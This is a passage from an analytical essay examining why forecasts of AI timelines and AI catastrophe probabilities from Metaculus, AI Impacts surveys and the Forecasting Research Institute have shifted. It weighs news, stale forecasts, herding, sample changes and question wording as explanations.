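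The researchers weren't fully isolated either. They could read about Metaculus in the news, talk to colleagues or remember previous results. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation links to past surveys, though the linked documents don't emphasize extinction. So the comparison is between people who see a median on the page and people who may have seen one somewhere else.

The sample changed too. AI Impacts contacted authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and were less likely to respond, so a change in who answers can move the median even if nobody changes their mind. About 10% of those invited replied to the December 2024 survey, compared with 15% in 2023. Researchers at the leading AI companies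 are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from.

Wording is less of a problem, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of earlier years. Small differences between questions can change the answers enormously. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. The date for full automation also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023, as did the date for high-level machine intelligence.

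### A small team and an expert panel

Individual forecasters can revise in either direction without a crowd to slow them down. For example, JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting*, which isn't a very strong source, reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, had moved their median for AGI from 2027 to 2030 by January 2026. They reportedly blamed the slower-than-expected deployment of AI agents in 2025.

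That reason is based on news, though part of the three-year change must also come from the passage of time. Still, the shift is evidence that its authors weren't simply defending their number, even though the forecast had become famous for its early date. Clarke's survey of deference took place too early to show whether their followers moved with them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is a better place to look for slow revisions, but its medians can hide wide disagreement. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. When opinions are this far apart, replacing a modest number of panelists could move the median by several points. The institute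 can avoid this problem by comparing each expert's answers with that expert's earlier ones.

### No usable series for AI risk

Probabilities of catastrophe would suit these tests better than median dates in one respect, because the expected change in a coherent person's probability is zero. But nobody seems to have published a series of these probabilities long and consistent enough to test.

The AI Impacts surveys come closest to showing a drift. Their median probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. But the median can jump this far when very few people change their minds, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents in the later survey gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead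 of 10%, the median would have been below 10%. In 2023, the median was 5% on some versions and already 10% on one.

AI Impacts has asked a similar question about "extremely bad" outcomes since 2016, and the median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Even with a fourth survey, the series would have only three revisions, or two pairs of successive revisions, which is far too few to measure momentum.

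Other comparisons give different answers. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity. A Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr reports these medians:

| By | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

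In the institute's 2022 tournament, the corresponding medians for 2100 were 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters. The difference between the tournament's and the panel's expert medians is more likely to come from recruiting different experts than from a change in experts' views. Treating the two as a trend would imply that experts had become less than half as worried, just as AI Impacts' researchers had apparently become twice as worried.

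Older surveys are even harder to compare with newer ones. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* compared its figures with a poll from a 2008 conference, but that poll covered only the chance that superintelligent AI would cause extinction by 2100, leaving out later disasters and those short of extinction. The method of asking also matters. In October 2022, 42 people interested in AI risk gave an average probability of 42% that advanced AI, if invented, would lead to catastrophe. When the same people gave probabilities for the separate steps leading to a catastrophe, multiplying these produced only 22%. A difference that large between two surveys would look like a major shift in opinion.

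Timeline forecasts can't substitute for the missing evidence on risk estimates, because a predictable fall in timelines wouldn't imply a predictable rise in risk estimates. Between 2016 and 2023, the median date for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' surveys came forward by 14 years, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. Timelines and risk estimates are related, since the institute's experts and superforecasters both roughly doubled their probabilities of catastrophe when asked to assume rapid AI progress. But someone can expect AI sooner and also become more confident that people will control it.

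### Five explanations for the same chart

The timelines do permit some comparison between explanations, because each one predicts something different:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| News | Groups that can't see each other's answers move soon after the same events, and then stop |
| Stale forecasts | People who return move all the way to what the evidence supports, while old forecasts hold the median back |
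| Herding | People who return or join stop short, near the displayed median, and people who can't see it go further |
| A changing pool of forecasters | The median moves even though people who forecast both before and after haven't changed their minds |
| Changed wording | The median jumps when the text changes, and only on that question |

News is the best-supported explanation. Metaculus users and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed both moved to much earlier dates in the early 2020s, and AI Impacts' questions stayed almost the same. This shows that news explains a good part of the movement, but not that either group moved as soon as it should have. The researchers shifted late, which suggests that many of them should have moved sooner.

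Changed wording can't explain much of the AI Impacts series, but it could have affected the Metaculus forecasts. An older copy of the weakly general question has the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Someone who read only that title might have imagined a much more capable system, and therefore forecast a later date, than someone who read only the current one. Careful forecasters rely more on the detailed criteria, but users had proposed clarifying ambiguities in those too. To measure the effect, we would need the date of each edit and the forecasts made just before and after it.

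The median on Metaculus may well have moved because the pool of forecasters changed. The question on weakly general AI had 1,523 forecasters in February 2025 and 1,663 in July. If the 140 newcomers had made the most recent forecasts, the platform's usual weighting would have given them about 83% of the total weight. Their actual share was smaller because some older users had also returned, but the newcomers could easily have moved the median five months earlier over that period, even if nobody else had changed their forecast.

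The same weights make stale forecasts a less likely cause of a long drift. Some forecasts were clearly stale, since it is hard to see why an active forecaster would give a 4% chance that AGI had already arrived. But as long as enough people keep joining or returning, stale forecasts can't slow the median's movement for years, whereas new forecasts that copy an old median could.

That makes herding more plausible than it would be on a platform with a simple average, but the published medians can't confirm it, because an anchored crowd and a crowd that rarely updates can follow exactly the same path in the model of a slow aggregate. The jump from 2036 to 2043 in two months is also hard to reconcile with a crowd that stays close to the displayed number, unless only a small part of the crowd was active.

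Researchers could test this further with Metaculus's individual forecasts. They could measure how much people changed their dates if they forecast general AI both before April 2022 and soon afterward. If most went straight to the mid-2030s, they weren't anchoring on the old median. If they moved only partway and then kept moving their dates earlier over their next few updates, anchoring or caution would be a more likely explanation than a change in who was forecasting. Researchers could also check whether first-time forecasters who joined just after a large jump clustered around the new median, as they should if they were copying it. These checks wouldn't fully separate herding from learning, because nobody was randomly prevented from seeing the median.
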